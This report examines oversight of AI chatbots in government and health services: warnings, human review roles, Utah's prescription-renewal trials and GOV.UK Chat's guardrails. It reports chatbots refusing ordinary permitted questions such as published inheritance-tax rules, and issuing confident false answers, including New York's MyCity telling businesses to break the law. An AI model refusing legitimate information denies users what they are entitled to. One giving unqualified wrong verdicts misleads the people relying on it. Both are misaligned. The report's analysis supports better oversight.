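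In a second experiment, readers had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Their score for telling correct answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to mean much.

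Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, participants were better at judging whether the model's answers were correct, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, participants followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, whereas the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

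This result seems to conflict with the medical experiment, where expressing doubt improved people's answers. The results probably differ because participants in the medical experiment could search the web and had only two answers to choose from, while those in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues had four options and only their own knowledge. Telling the woman that an answer is doubtful will therefore help her mainly if she also gets a way to settle the question, such as a helpline number.

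Showing uncertainty in finer detail can reassure readers instead of encouraging them to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing uncertainty and found that marking individual tokens raised agreement with the AI. Participants who saw these marks were also more confident in their own answers than those who saw uncertainty marked at the level of relations.

### General warnings

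Many services print a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the chat. This is easy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues find only weak and mixed evidence that general warnings work. In one randomised trial they review, medical students shown such a warning took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often as those shown none. In another experiment, with 400 people, a permanent disclaimer and two other measures reduced overreliance in some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. People can become more suspicious of good answers as well as bad ones.

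Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. They add that no study they reviewed compared high-risk and low-risk topics in the same experiment, so it is unknown whether readers are naturally more careful about, say, medicines than opening hours.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested with 500 American adults whether a longer and better warning would help. One group saw only the standard warning. The other four first read cards that each described a risk, with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, with or without further cards on how language models work. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations.

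Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the standard line. Health-specific cards lowered trust further, while explaining how models work had no clear additional effect. Confidence in deciding when to use a language model did not rise. It averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study measured trust and self-reported confidence, but participants never had to accept or reject an answer. Lower trust could therefore mean that they would catch more errors or that they would ignore more good advice. Lower confidence is just as ambiguous, because in the group with the standard line, people who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt most certain about when to use them. Some loss of certainty may have benefited them. Many participants wrote afterwards that people should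 verify important information, but few specified what they would check or how.

### Choices for the interface

These findings favour putting a warning beside the statement it concerns and including something the reader can do. For the Heating Grant, "This answer assumes that you do not live in a care home. If you do, you cannot get the grant" is better than a general warning at the bottom of the screen. The experiments above compared wording and format rather than position, so the operator still has to test placement. The operator should also avoid labels such as "official answer" or "checked", because Blanchard and colleagues point out that promoting a tool as reliable can suppress the scepticism its disclaimer is supposed to create.

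The system should express doubt when its measured confidence in an answer is just above the minimum for giving one. The operator should write a few fixed phrases, have program code choose among them, and include the helpline number each time. These warnings won't flag mistakes in answers with high measured confidence. Readers need the source to catch those.

Since most people won't open a link, the reply itself should show the sentence that gives the rule and the date of the page. Code should copy that sentence directly from the page, because a summary by the model could repeat the model's mistake. The reply should also keep the list of facts described earlier, which readers can check without knowing any rules. Everything else should be short, except conditions and deadlines.

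Each choice needs its own comparison:

| Choice | Compare with | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Care-home warning beside the answer | The same warning at the bottom of the screen | Care-home residents who realise that they cannot claim |
| Doubt expressed on borderline answers | The same answers without it | Correct and wrong answers accepted, calls to the helpline |
| Rule quoted in the reply | A link only | Wrong answers accepted, time taken |
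| Short reply | A longer reply with the same conditions | Wrong answers accepted, deadlines remembered |

These tests can use the invented situations from the trial described earlier. People may become unusually wary if half the answers are wrong, so giving each person ten answers, one of them wrong, is more realistic. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested colour-coded confidence in a similar way. Participants compared pairs of cars, and the researchers set up the system to be mostly right in the first two tasks and likely to make a mistake in the third.

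To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385 people.

The nine correct answers shown to each person test whether the new version also makes people reject good advice. The operator can log clicks to measure how often people try to check an answer, and ask participants after their last decision which answers they had doubted. If they doubted the wrong answer but didn't open the source, checking takes too much effort. If they opened it and still accepted the answer, the page is probably too hard to understand, and the benefits staff should rewrite it before anyone adds another warning.

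## The supervisory roles people now fill, and how well they work

Readers miss many wrong answers even when a reply shows its source, so operators often put a trained person back into the process. That person may approve every answer before the user sees it or only read a few past answers each month, and the service gets closer to direct deployment as they do less.

| Role | Example | What the reviewer sees | When | Power | What tends to escape |
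|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah | The facts the system gathered and its recommendation | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Refuse or ask for more | Facts the system never asked for |
| Watches live | AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, at a Boston clinic | The whole conversation | Within seconds | Stop the chat, correct it afterwards | Omissions, which leave nothing on the screen to notice |
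| Takes over escalated cases | Hippocratic AI, whose agents hand over to nurses | Only what the system passes on | While the patient waits | Decide the case | Errors the system does not recognise |
| Reviews a sample | Legion, another company in Utah, in its planned last stage | Random past cases | Up to a month later | Report faults, so that the service changes | Rare errors, and all harm already done |

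### Approving every answer

An approver can catch any error that is visible in the draft. But if the Heating Grant assistant never asks whether the woman lives in a care home, the adviser who reads its draft sees a 68-year-old with £11,000 and a "Yes" that looks correct. Approvers therefore need either permission to contact the user or a record that doesn't come from the system.

Google designed an earlier version of AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) for this role. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), the system took the patient's history and ended the conversation without giving medical advice. It sent possible diagnoses and a treatment plan only to a supervising doctor, who had to approve any advice. In simulated consultations, AMIE prepared better histories, diagnoses and plans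 for the supervising doctor than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors did. The design prevents the system from giving a patient bad advice directly, but the doctor still relies on it to ask the right questions.

### Watching live

Brodeur and colleagues then let AMIE present possible diagnoses to real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a large Boston clinic chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. One of seven trained physicians watched each chat through a shared screen, unseen by the patient. The physician had to interrupt if anyone was in immediate danger, if the chat seriously distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

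The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but they added something in three. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, and its top suggestion was right for 56%. Physicians who did not know who had written each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans as about as safe as those of the patients' own doctors, but less practical and less cost-effective.

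No stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three. The researchers switched to a faster model after 50 chats, so the upper bound for each version alone is nearly 6%. Clinic staff had filtered out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so it did not test whether AMIE sends people to hospital when it should. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more cooperative.

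This arrangement takes a physician's full attention for every chat, so it makes sense for a trial but saves staff no time. Other health chatbots use versions that need less staff time. Staff monitor all replies from Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and contact patients after an inappropriate one. A physician has to rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the health company Alan, within 15 minutes. A correction after 15 minutes can still help someone who is deciding whether to see a doctor, but it comes too late if the person has already taken a tablet.

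### Taking over difficult cases

Many services call in a person only when the system detects a problem. Hippocratic AI restricts its agents to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis, and the agents hand over to nurses. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. The clinician has full authority over these cases and can ask new questions, but never sees a case that the system wrongly classifies as routine.

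Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, measured how much can escape this way. Their automated checks either delivered a model's medical answer or withheld it for a clinician. On 2,935 scenarios based on hospital records, Llama 3.1 70B delivered no answer that broke the researchers' safety rules. Yet an emergency physician who read 30 of the delivered answers judged five potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. All five contained errors of medical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result, which the rules did not cover. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true share could be from 7% to 34%, but even 7% is well above the automated score of zero. An operator should therefore have experts read a sample of the cases that the system did not escalate.

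The workload also depends on the model. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 delivered more than 99% of its answers directly, while the weakest model delivered fewer than half. The money an operator saves by choosing a cheaper model may therefore go to paying clinicians.

### Reviewing a sample afterwards

A reviewer of past cases has time to consult records and can notice patterns that nobody would see in a single answer. Review protects only later users, and only if somebody has to act on the findings. It works best for common faults. If the share of wrong answers rises from 1% to 5%, a monthly sample of 200 should contain about ten wrong answers instead of two. If 1 answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, the same sample has only an 18% chance of including at least one.

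### Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

Utah is trying to move one service through several of these roles. In January 2026 the state announced a one-year agreement with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. It cannot start a treatment or change a dose.

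Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system compares the photo with prescription records from Surescripts, a national network. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent changes in health and whether the medicine still works. A case goes to a doctor if the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the case is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor.

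The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it, and in the third, a doctor checks only a random sample. The agreement applies the initial review to the first 250 patients, but Becker's Hospital Review reported 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 medicines would average fewer than two per medicine. Even if none of 250 renewals were unsafe, that would only show that the rate of unsafe renewals is below about 1.2%.

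#### Results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's results after five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests they amount to:

| The system's decision | The doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
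| Pass to a doctor | Overcautious | 87 |

Without prior approval, the 65 renewals in the second row would have gone straight to the pharmacy, though they were not necessarily dangerous. In an earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state rated the disagreements up to then as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. After about three months, it knew of no serious safety incident but had no robust evidence of benefit. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that doctors still had to approve every renewal in October and that the results come from a limited number of cases.

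The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, but they relied on information the system had gathered, so this figure does not test whether the system asked the right questions. A record from the patient's usual clinic would provide an independent check. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to require access to such records. Doctronic also compiles the agreement rates itself.

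#### Criticism

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. They had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused because a doctor was reviewing every decision. That is a reasonable defence of the current phase, but the board was worried about later phases, which would allow the system to authorise renewals independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". TechTarget summarises a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who finds it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for injuries and warns that a company can change a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny. The state's conditions matter more because the federal medicines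 regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctronic's best argument is that its system should be compared with how prescriptions are actually renewed. The company points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew them without contacting the patient, and that patients suffer when they run out of medicine. A trial that compares the system with a careful doctor doesn't account for either problem. But the company's claim that its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 cases is weak support for using the system for renewals, since those cases were urgent-care consultations.

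### How much unsafe advice gets past reviewers

If 5% of drafts are unsafe and reviewers catch 80% of those, then

0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01,

so 1% of answers are still unsafe when they reach users. For a service that gives a million answers a month, that is 10,000. To get down to 1 in 10,000 answers, reviewers would have to catch 99.8% of the unsafe drafts.

This assumes that a reviewer reads every draft. If u is the share of drafts that are unsafe, s the share of those that a reviewer sees in time, and c the share of the seen ones that the reviewer catches, the share of unsafe answers reaching users is

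u × (1 − s × c).

In the Boston study, doctors completed a survey for 60 cases. In 16 of these (27%), they had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before seeing the patient, partly because staff had to transfer the files by hand. If reviewers missed the same share of unsafe drafts, 2.1% of answers would be unsafe instead of 1%. With an escalation rule that picks up 60% of unsafe drafts, 2.6% of answers would be unsafe.

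Human reviewers often catch fewer errors than operators assume. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement or other evidence points against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

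Reviewers also need time. Reading a million answers a month at one minute each would occupy about 104 full-time staff. With 50 staff, each answer would get less than 30 seconds, which is hardly enough time to look up a rule. Patil and colleagues warn that clinicians who review AI-written notes too quickly may leave omissions and unsupported details in them. Better models do not necessarily solve this problem, because people may check less carefully when they rarely find errors. If the share of unsafe drafts fell from 5% to 1% but reviewers stopped catching any, users might be no safer than before.

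In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask. He argued that the requirement then makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts responsibility to the staff who operate it. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Utah relied on human oversight in this way when it told the medical board that the trial was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor reviews every decision. The state gave no measurement of how many unsafe renewals those doctors catch.

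### When review helps

There is evidence that review can help, and Green's argument does not show that it is useless. Wu and colleagues cite a study across 16 medical specialties in which pharmacists working with a language model were 1.5 times as good at detecting serious harm as pharmacists alone, and simulations in which clinicians reliably caught unsafe AI recommendations. Patil and colleagues describe two randomised trials with GPT-4. Access to the model improved doctors' decisions about how to manage patients, but not their diagnostic reasoning. Utah's doctors questioned 9% of the proposed renewals, so they were not simply approving everything.

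The pharmacists' result is encouraging because they had a specific task and their own expertise. An operator can create similar conditions by showing advisers the relevant rule beside the draft and having them write down their own decision on some cases before they see the system's. To measure how often reviewers catch unsafe drafts, the operator can mix known examples into the ordinary work and intercept any that reviewers approve.

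### When to move to a less involved role

An operator should test the next role while the current one is in place. For the Heating Grant, advisers continue to approve every reply while the escalation rule runs in the background, and the operator counts the serious errors in replies that the rule would have let through. As with graded test answers, finding no serious errors in 3,000 of these replies would support a limit of 1 in 1,000, provided the advisers notice the errors. Patil and colleagues recommend this kind of silent testing for high-risk uses, and want evidence about both the model and how people work with it before anyone gives a system more autonomy.

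Legion's agreement sets unusually clear thresholds. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's 91% would meet neither threshold. But the thresholds allow four disagreements in 250 and nine in 1,000, which are compatible with true disagreement rates of about 3.6% and 1.6%. They also count a missing laboratory date the same as a dangerous renewal, so serious disagreements need their own, much lower limit. A doctor who approves everything also produces perfect agreement, so the agreement rate should count only if the planted drafts show that reviewers are still catching errors.

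Reviewing answers after release makes sense only if someone can undo the mistake in time. A doctor who finds a bad prescription renewal the next day may be able to phone the pharmacy before the patient collects it. An adviser who reads a wrong "No" two days after the assistant sent it can correct it in November, but not if it was sent on 30 January, because the deadline will have passed. The operator could let the assistant answer alone for most of the year and go back to prior approval in the last weeks before the deadline.

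Sampling requires evidence that serious errors are rare in every important group, and a fast way to learn of those the sample misses. Nolla, whose system prescribes acne creams in Utah, must report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Two doctors review every prescription for its first 100 patients, and the next stage covers 400. A second reviewer would reduce the 1% in the earlier calculation to 0.2% if the two made mistakes independently, but doctors who read the same incomplete history are likely to miss the same things.

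The operator can also reduce review for some topics before others. August AI, which will renew prescriptions in another of the state's trials, plans to start with lower-risk medicines from a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. It too will begin with prior approval and then move to review afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). For the Heating Grant, the operator could stop reviewing answers about the deadline long before it stops reviewing answers about joint savings.

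After a new model version, a rule change or a serious error, advisers should go back to approving every answer on the affected topics until the tests have been repeated. The operator therefore has to keep enough trained advisers available even after it stops using them every day, and include their cost when it calculates what automation saves.

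## Safeguards that act without a supervisor

If nobody reads an answer before the user does, the service has to rely on automatic checks. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, is one of the best documented services of this kind. Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official record of the version in use in October 2025, describes human review as something the user does. The service shows users which pages informed the answer and encourages them to check those pages.

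### One question through GOV.UK Chat

Suppose that the Heating Grant had a page on GOV.UK, and that the woman with £11,000 in savings put her question to the chatbot.

Her answer depends first on which pages the system can use. A filter reduces GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000 by removing content unsuitable for a chatbot and the types of document likely to contain personal data. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the search index. This is the main protection against outdated facts, but it fails if the department overlooks a page.

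The system splits the pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 sections, about seven per page, and keeps each heading with its text. Without its heading, "You must claim by 31 January" could refer to any benefit. But if the savings limit and the care-home rule are in different sections, the search may return only the limit, and the reply will probably omit the exclusion.

When the question arrives, program code checks it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the whole question if it finds one. The code recognises only patterns, such as 16 digits in a row, so a diagnosis written in ordinary words gets through. A language model then checks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate response. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation from Government Digital Service, this check returns only a pass or a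 fail. Developers call such checks guardrails, meaning checks that are separate from the model's answer and can block or change the user's request or the reply. Neither check makes the reply to an honest question more accurate.

The next safeguard is routing, in which a language model sorts the question by intent and chooses a type of response from a fixed set. A greeting, a request for advice and a question about official guidance therefore get different treatment, and irrelevant and harmful requests don't reach the answering step. If a question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what the user means. Government Digital Service added this feature because some people in the first pilot got no answer to vaguely worded questions. It may not help the woman, because "I am 68 and have £11,000 in savings" isn't ambiguous, and only someone who has read the rules would think to ask where she lives.

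The search compares meanings instead of exact words, so "help with my gas bill" can find a page headed "Heating Grant". A second step ranks more current and relevant document types higher, using weights that the Government Digital Service worked out with its content designers. Both steps reduce the risk of answering from the wrong page.

The model then receives the sections, with their headings and page descriptions, and an instruction to answer only from them. This guards against unsupported and false statements. The system also asks the model to ignore its training data, but that doesn't guarantee that it will. The models that Abbas and colleagues tested gave old figures from memory. If GOV.UK doesn't contain a complete answer, the model gives a partial one and points to the nearest guidance. The model also uses earlier messages as context, so *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the page of instructions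 for users, advises clearing the chat before a new subject to make answers more accurate. For example, a woman who has just asked about her mother in a care home would benefit from clearing the chat before asking about herself.

Finally, another call to a language model checks the draft against numbered rules and returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the draft breaks. The published examples of what it checks for include personal data, advice on anything illegal, political rhetoric, and unsuitable tone or quality. They don't include a check for missing conditions. The reply "Yes. You are over 66 and your savings are below £12,000" contains no personal data, is polite and cites its source, so it could pass all these checks.

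The woman receives an answer with links to the pages behind it. The links are the last safeguard against any fault in the answer, but a weak one, because most readers don't open them and some can't. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that, according to the app's accessibility statement of March 2026, people navigating with an external keyboard on Android could not select individual links in the chatbot's replies.

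### What an output check costs

The final check predates the first pilot. *Output guardrails* (2024), the Government Digital Service's note of the design decision, explains that testers who deliberately attacked the system had exposed problems that the team did not think better instructions could fix. The team considered a separate model call for each rule, one call for all the rules, and a model trained specially for the task. Separate calls would have been easier to inspect but slower and more expensive, so the team chose a single call.

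The note singles out false alarms as something to watch, because they deprive users of good answers. They add up quickly. If each of ten rules wrongly stops 1% of good answers, independently of the others, together they stop

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Checking also takes time. In the pilots an answer took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies. Most commercial assistants show text as the model produces it. If GOV.UK Chat did the same, users would read the beginning of an answer before the system had checked the rest. The team is considering this change but expects to have to redesign some of the guardrails.

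### Information or advice

GOV.UK Chat offers information and refuses to give advice. As a scope limit this sounds clear, but the service has not applied it consistently.

*Government launches AI chatbot*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a writer's attempts to learn from the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The chatbot replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt, it replied that the response did not meet its content guidelines and might be unclear, misleading or professional advice. She rephrased the question and still got no answer. Yet the government publishes its inheritance tax rules, and a list of the exemptions would have been information, not advice.

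The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, had the opposite experience. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a test in which its testers gave their pension as £33,000 and asked whether they had to pay back their heating payment. The chatbot began its answer with a plain "No". To the person asking, that is a judgement on their own case, whatever the operator calls it. The answer is also unsafe because the rule depends on total taxable income, and someone with other income could be over the £35,000 threshold, though the chatbot did go on to suggest checking this.

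A more useful boundary would let the service state any published rule, but give a verdict on someone's case only if it has collected every fact the rule uses. Otherwise, it should say which facts are missing. By that test, the service should answer the inheritance tax question, but reply to the pension question with "Only if your total taxable income is over £35,000. Do you have any other income?"

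### What the pilots measured

| | First pilot, on the website | Second pilot, in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |

The team judged each version by the six criteria listed earlier. The service's accuracy score rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90% at the latest, so the share of deficient answers fell from 24% to 10%. It is unclear how much of this large improvement came from the safeguards, because the service also switched from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, and the Government Digital Service partly credits better models.

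Assessors, who include subject experts and automated tools, rate an answer "accurate" only if it meets all the standards of published government content. Many of the answers they mark down address only part of the question. The 10% therefore includes omissions, and some of it may be harmless.

The chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% applies to the questions it answers, then out of every 100 in-scope questions

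100 × 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 79 get a fully accurate answer,

100 × 0.88 × 0.10 ≈ 9 get a deficient one, and

12 get none.

Many people who saw a headline of "90% accurate" would expect 90 good answers. Whether it is reasonable to refuse 12 questions to avoid more errors depends on the abstention threshold, and the service has not published one.

It also has not published the rate of serious errors, or said how many of the nine deficient answers left out a minor detail and how many would have cost somebody money. If the 90% comes from the review in the second pilot, it rests on about 1,180 answers, which puts the margin of error below two percentage points. That is precise enough for an average, but even if none of those answers contained a serious error, the result would show only that the rate of serious errors was below about 1 in 390. That limit is far above the 1 in 10,000 in the Heating Grant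 claim. Results by topic and by type of user have not been published either. The test questions and their ideal answers were not public as of October 2025, so outsiders can't check the claim that the chatbot scores higher than consumer assistants on government questions.

Some of the other figures are less certain than they look. The team analysed only 45 survey responses from app users, of whom 33 (73%) found the chatbot useful and 29 (64%) were satisfied. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. Guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts in the pilots, but by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of new attempts could still succeed if they resemble the old ones. The 508 would also not include any attempt that succeeded without anyone noticing.

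The chatbot's advantage over search is also more modest than the launch publicity suggests. According to the official record of October 2025, user research found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only comparable to the site's search box. Users considered it a better starting point for exploring a topic, because it combines information from several pages.

### After the launch

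The chatbot became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and officially launched in May. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in its first weeks, and that performance was at "the same level" as in the recent pilot, but gives no percentage. If all 15,000 questions were in scope, about 1,300 answers would have been deficient at the pilot's rates.

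Later announcements add little. In July, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026) reported thousands of users. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), from August, still calls the tool experimental and is mostly about the interface. New users see three screens explaining what the chatbot is for, that it can make mistakes and how their data is used. The article calls the risk of inaccuracy "small", which is hard to reconcile with one deficient answer in ten. It also mentions that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected of a government service, which is a reason for caution because impressed users may check its answers less.

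The website rollout is behind the app's. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) set out a plan to start with the app and then make the chatbot widely available across GOV.UK. In March 2026 the team expected to start testing on the website later in the year, and in May it told readers who asked that it planned to "explore" this. A web version already exists, according to the Government Digital Service's *Support GOV.UK Chat*, but in February only departments used it, for testing. The delay limits the harm an undetected fault can do, but it also excludes people without a fairly recent smartphone.

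Ministers have not filled the gaps in the evidence. Asked in the House of Lords how effective the chatbot was, the government said it relied on structured user testing and independent evaluation (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The answer named no evaluator and gave no accuracy figures. The only result it reported was that the system had blocked every attempt to get round its safeguards during the October 2025 pilot.

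### What outsiders found

Journalists and tax specialists have tried the public version. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports questions from Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, who also supplied the earlier childcare example.

| Question | Reply | Fault | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do I need a tax return for £5,000 of bank interest? | Below the £10,000 threshold, but other factors may apply | None | LITRG |
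| Is capital gains tax due if I give my sister a house? | No | False: the tax generally treats a gift as a sale at market value | LITRG |
| How does tax on rental income work? | Correct thresholds and registration deadline | Omits limits on deducting mortgage interest and new reporting rules | Which? |
| Must I declare two MacBooks sold for £1,300? | It depends on whether capital gains tax applies to the profit | Irrelevant: the tax does not cover a MacBook, according to Neidle | LBC |

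LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax seemed lower than 90%, but stressed that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax. Neither LITRG nor the other testers chose questions at random, so their results can't provide an error rate. The results do show how severe the errors can be. Someone who gives away a house because of a wrong "No" could face a large, unexpected tax bill.

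The rental question is the most instructive for a developer. The reply left out Making Tax Digital, a new reporting system that from April 2026 applies to landlords and self-employed people with income above £50,000. When the Which? writer asked about it by name, the chatbot explained the thresholds and dates in detail. The system therefore had access to the guidance but did not include it in the first answer, and a landlord who has never heard of the scheme won't know to ask about it.

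### Why retrieval does not remove errors

This problem is older than GOV.UK Chat. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to research tools that retrieve cases and statutes before answering. Some suppliers had advertised such tools as free of hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. One tool from LexisNexis and one from Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool did so on about a third. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%.

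Those rates describe products from 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones, but the causes are more durable. A search can return a case that resembles the user's problem but comes from the wrong jurisdiction, or one that a higher court has since overruled, and a model can misread a case that does apply. For a benefits question, the equivalent search error is returning a page about a similar grant in Scotland. With retrieval, a correct answer depends on the search finding every relevant passage and the model applying them correctly to the user, rather than on the model remembering the rule.

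The two steps multiply. Suppose that the search returns everything necessary for 95% of questions, that the model then answers correctly 96% of the time, and that every failed search leads to a faulty answer. Of 1,000 answers, 912 are good and 88 faulty. An output check that stops 30% of the faulty answers and 1% of the good ones leaves users with 903 good answers and 62 faulty ones. The operator could then improve either step:

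| Change | Good answers | Faulty answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 903 | 62 | 35 |
| Search succeeds for 98% of questions | 932 | 41 | 27 |
| Check stops 60% of faulty answers | 903 | 35 | 62 |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Improving the search helps everyone, whereas a stricter check removes errors by turning more people away. An operator must test the steps separately to find out which one to work on. *govuk-chat-evaluation*, a set of testing tools from the Government Digital Service, does this. Each test runs one component on a set of inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs.

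### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of its MyCity website. It ran on Microsoft's technology and, like GOV.UK Chat, drew on official web pages. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation, reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. The chatbot said that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in the city.

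These are confident false statements about central rules, and anyone who knew the city's law could have found them in an afternoon. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warnings on the page, but a warning does little for a landlord who has no reason to doubt the answer. Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, acknowledged that the chatbot was wrong in some areas and described this as part of improving a new technology. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that he intended to shut it down, citing its cost and poor performance.

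Both services used official sources, covered a limited subject and carried a disclaimer. The British team did more before launch, running two pilots, measuring answers against fixed criteria and delaying the general release until the scores improved. Yet the wrong answer about the gift to a sister, which resembles New York's errors, appeared after that testing. An operator's response once such an answer becomes public therefore matters as much as its record before launch. The least defensible response is to let the chatbot keep giving the same answer with a larger warning. An operator can add a rule within hours that sends questions on the affected topic to a person.

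### Building the missing check

The published guardrails of GOV.UK Chat deal mainly with what an answer should not contain. The Heating Grant assistant also needs a check on what its answers must contain. Benefits staff could list the required points for each topic, which for eligibility would be age, savings, care homes and the deadline. A second model would compare every draft with the list, and the system would send an incomplete draft back for another attempt.

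The Government Digital Service has ruled out fixes aimed at specific queries because its chatbot covers all of the government's guidance and every improvement has to work across all of it. That policy is sensible for so many pages, but it excludes the most direct remedy for omissions. A service for one benefit can have its four-item list. A general service could compromise by writing lists for the few dozen questions where a missing condition harms people most, and accepting weaker protection elsewhere.

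The lists need testing too. Staff can delete one condition from each of 300 correct replies and count how many the check stops. They should also run the complete replies to count false alarms.

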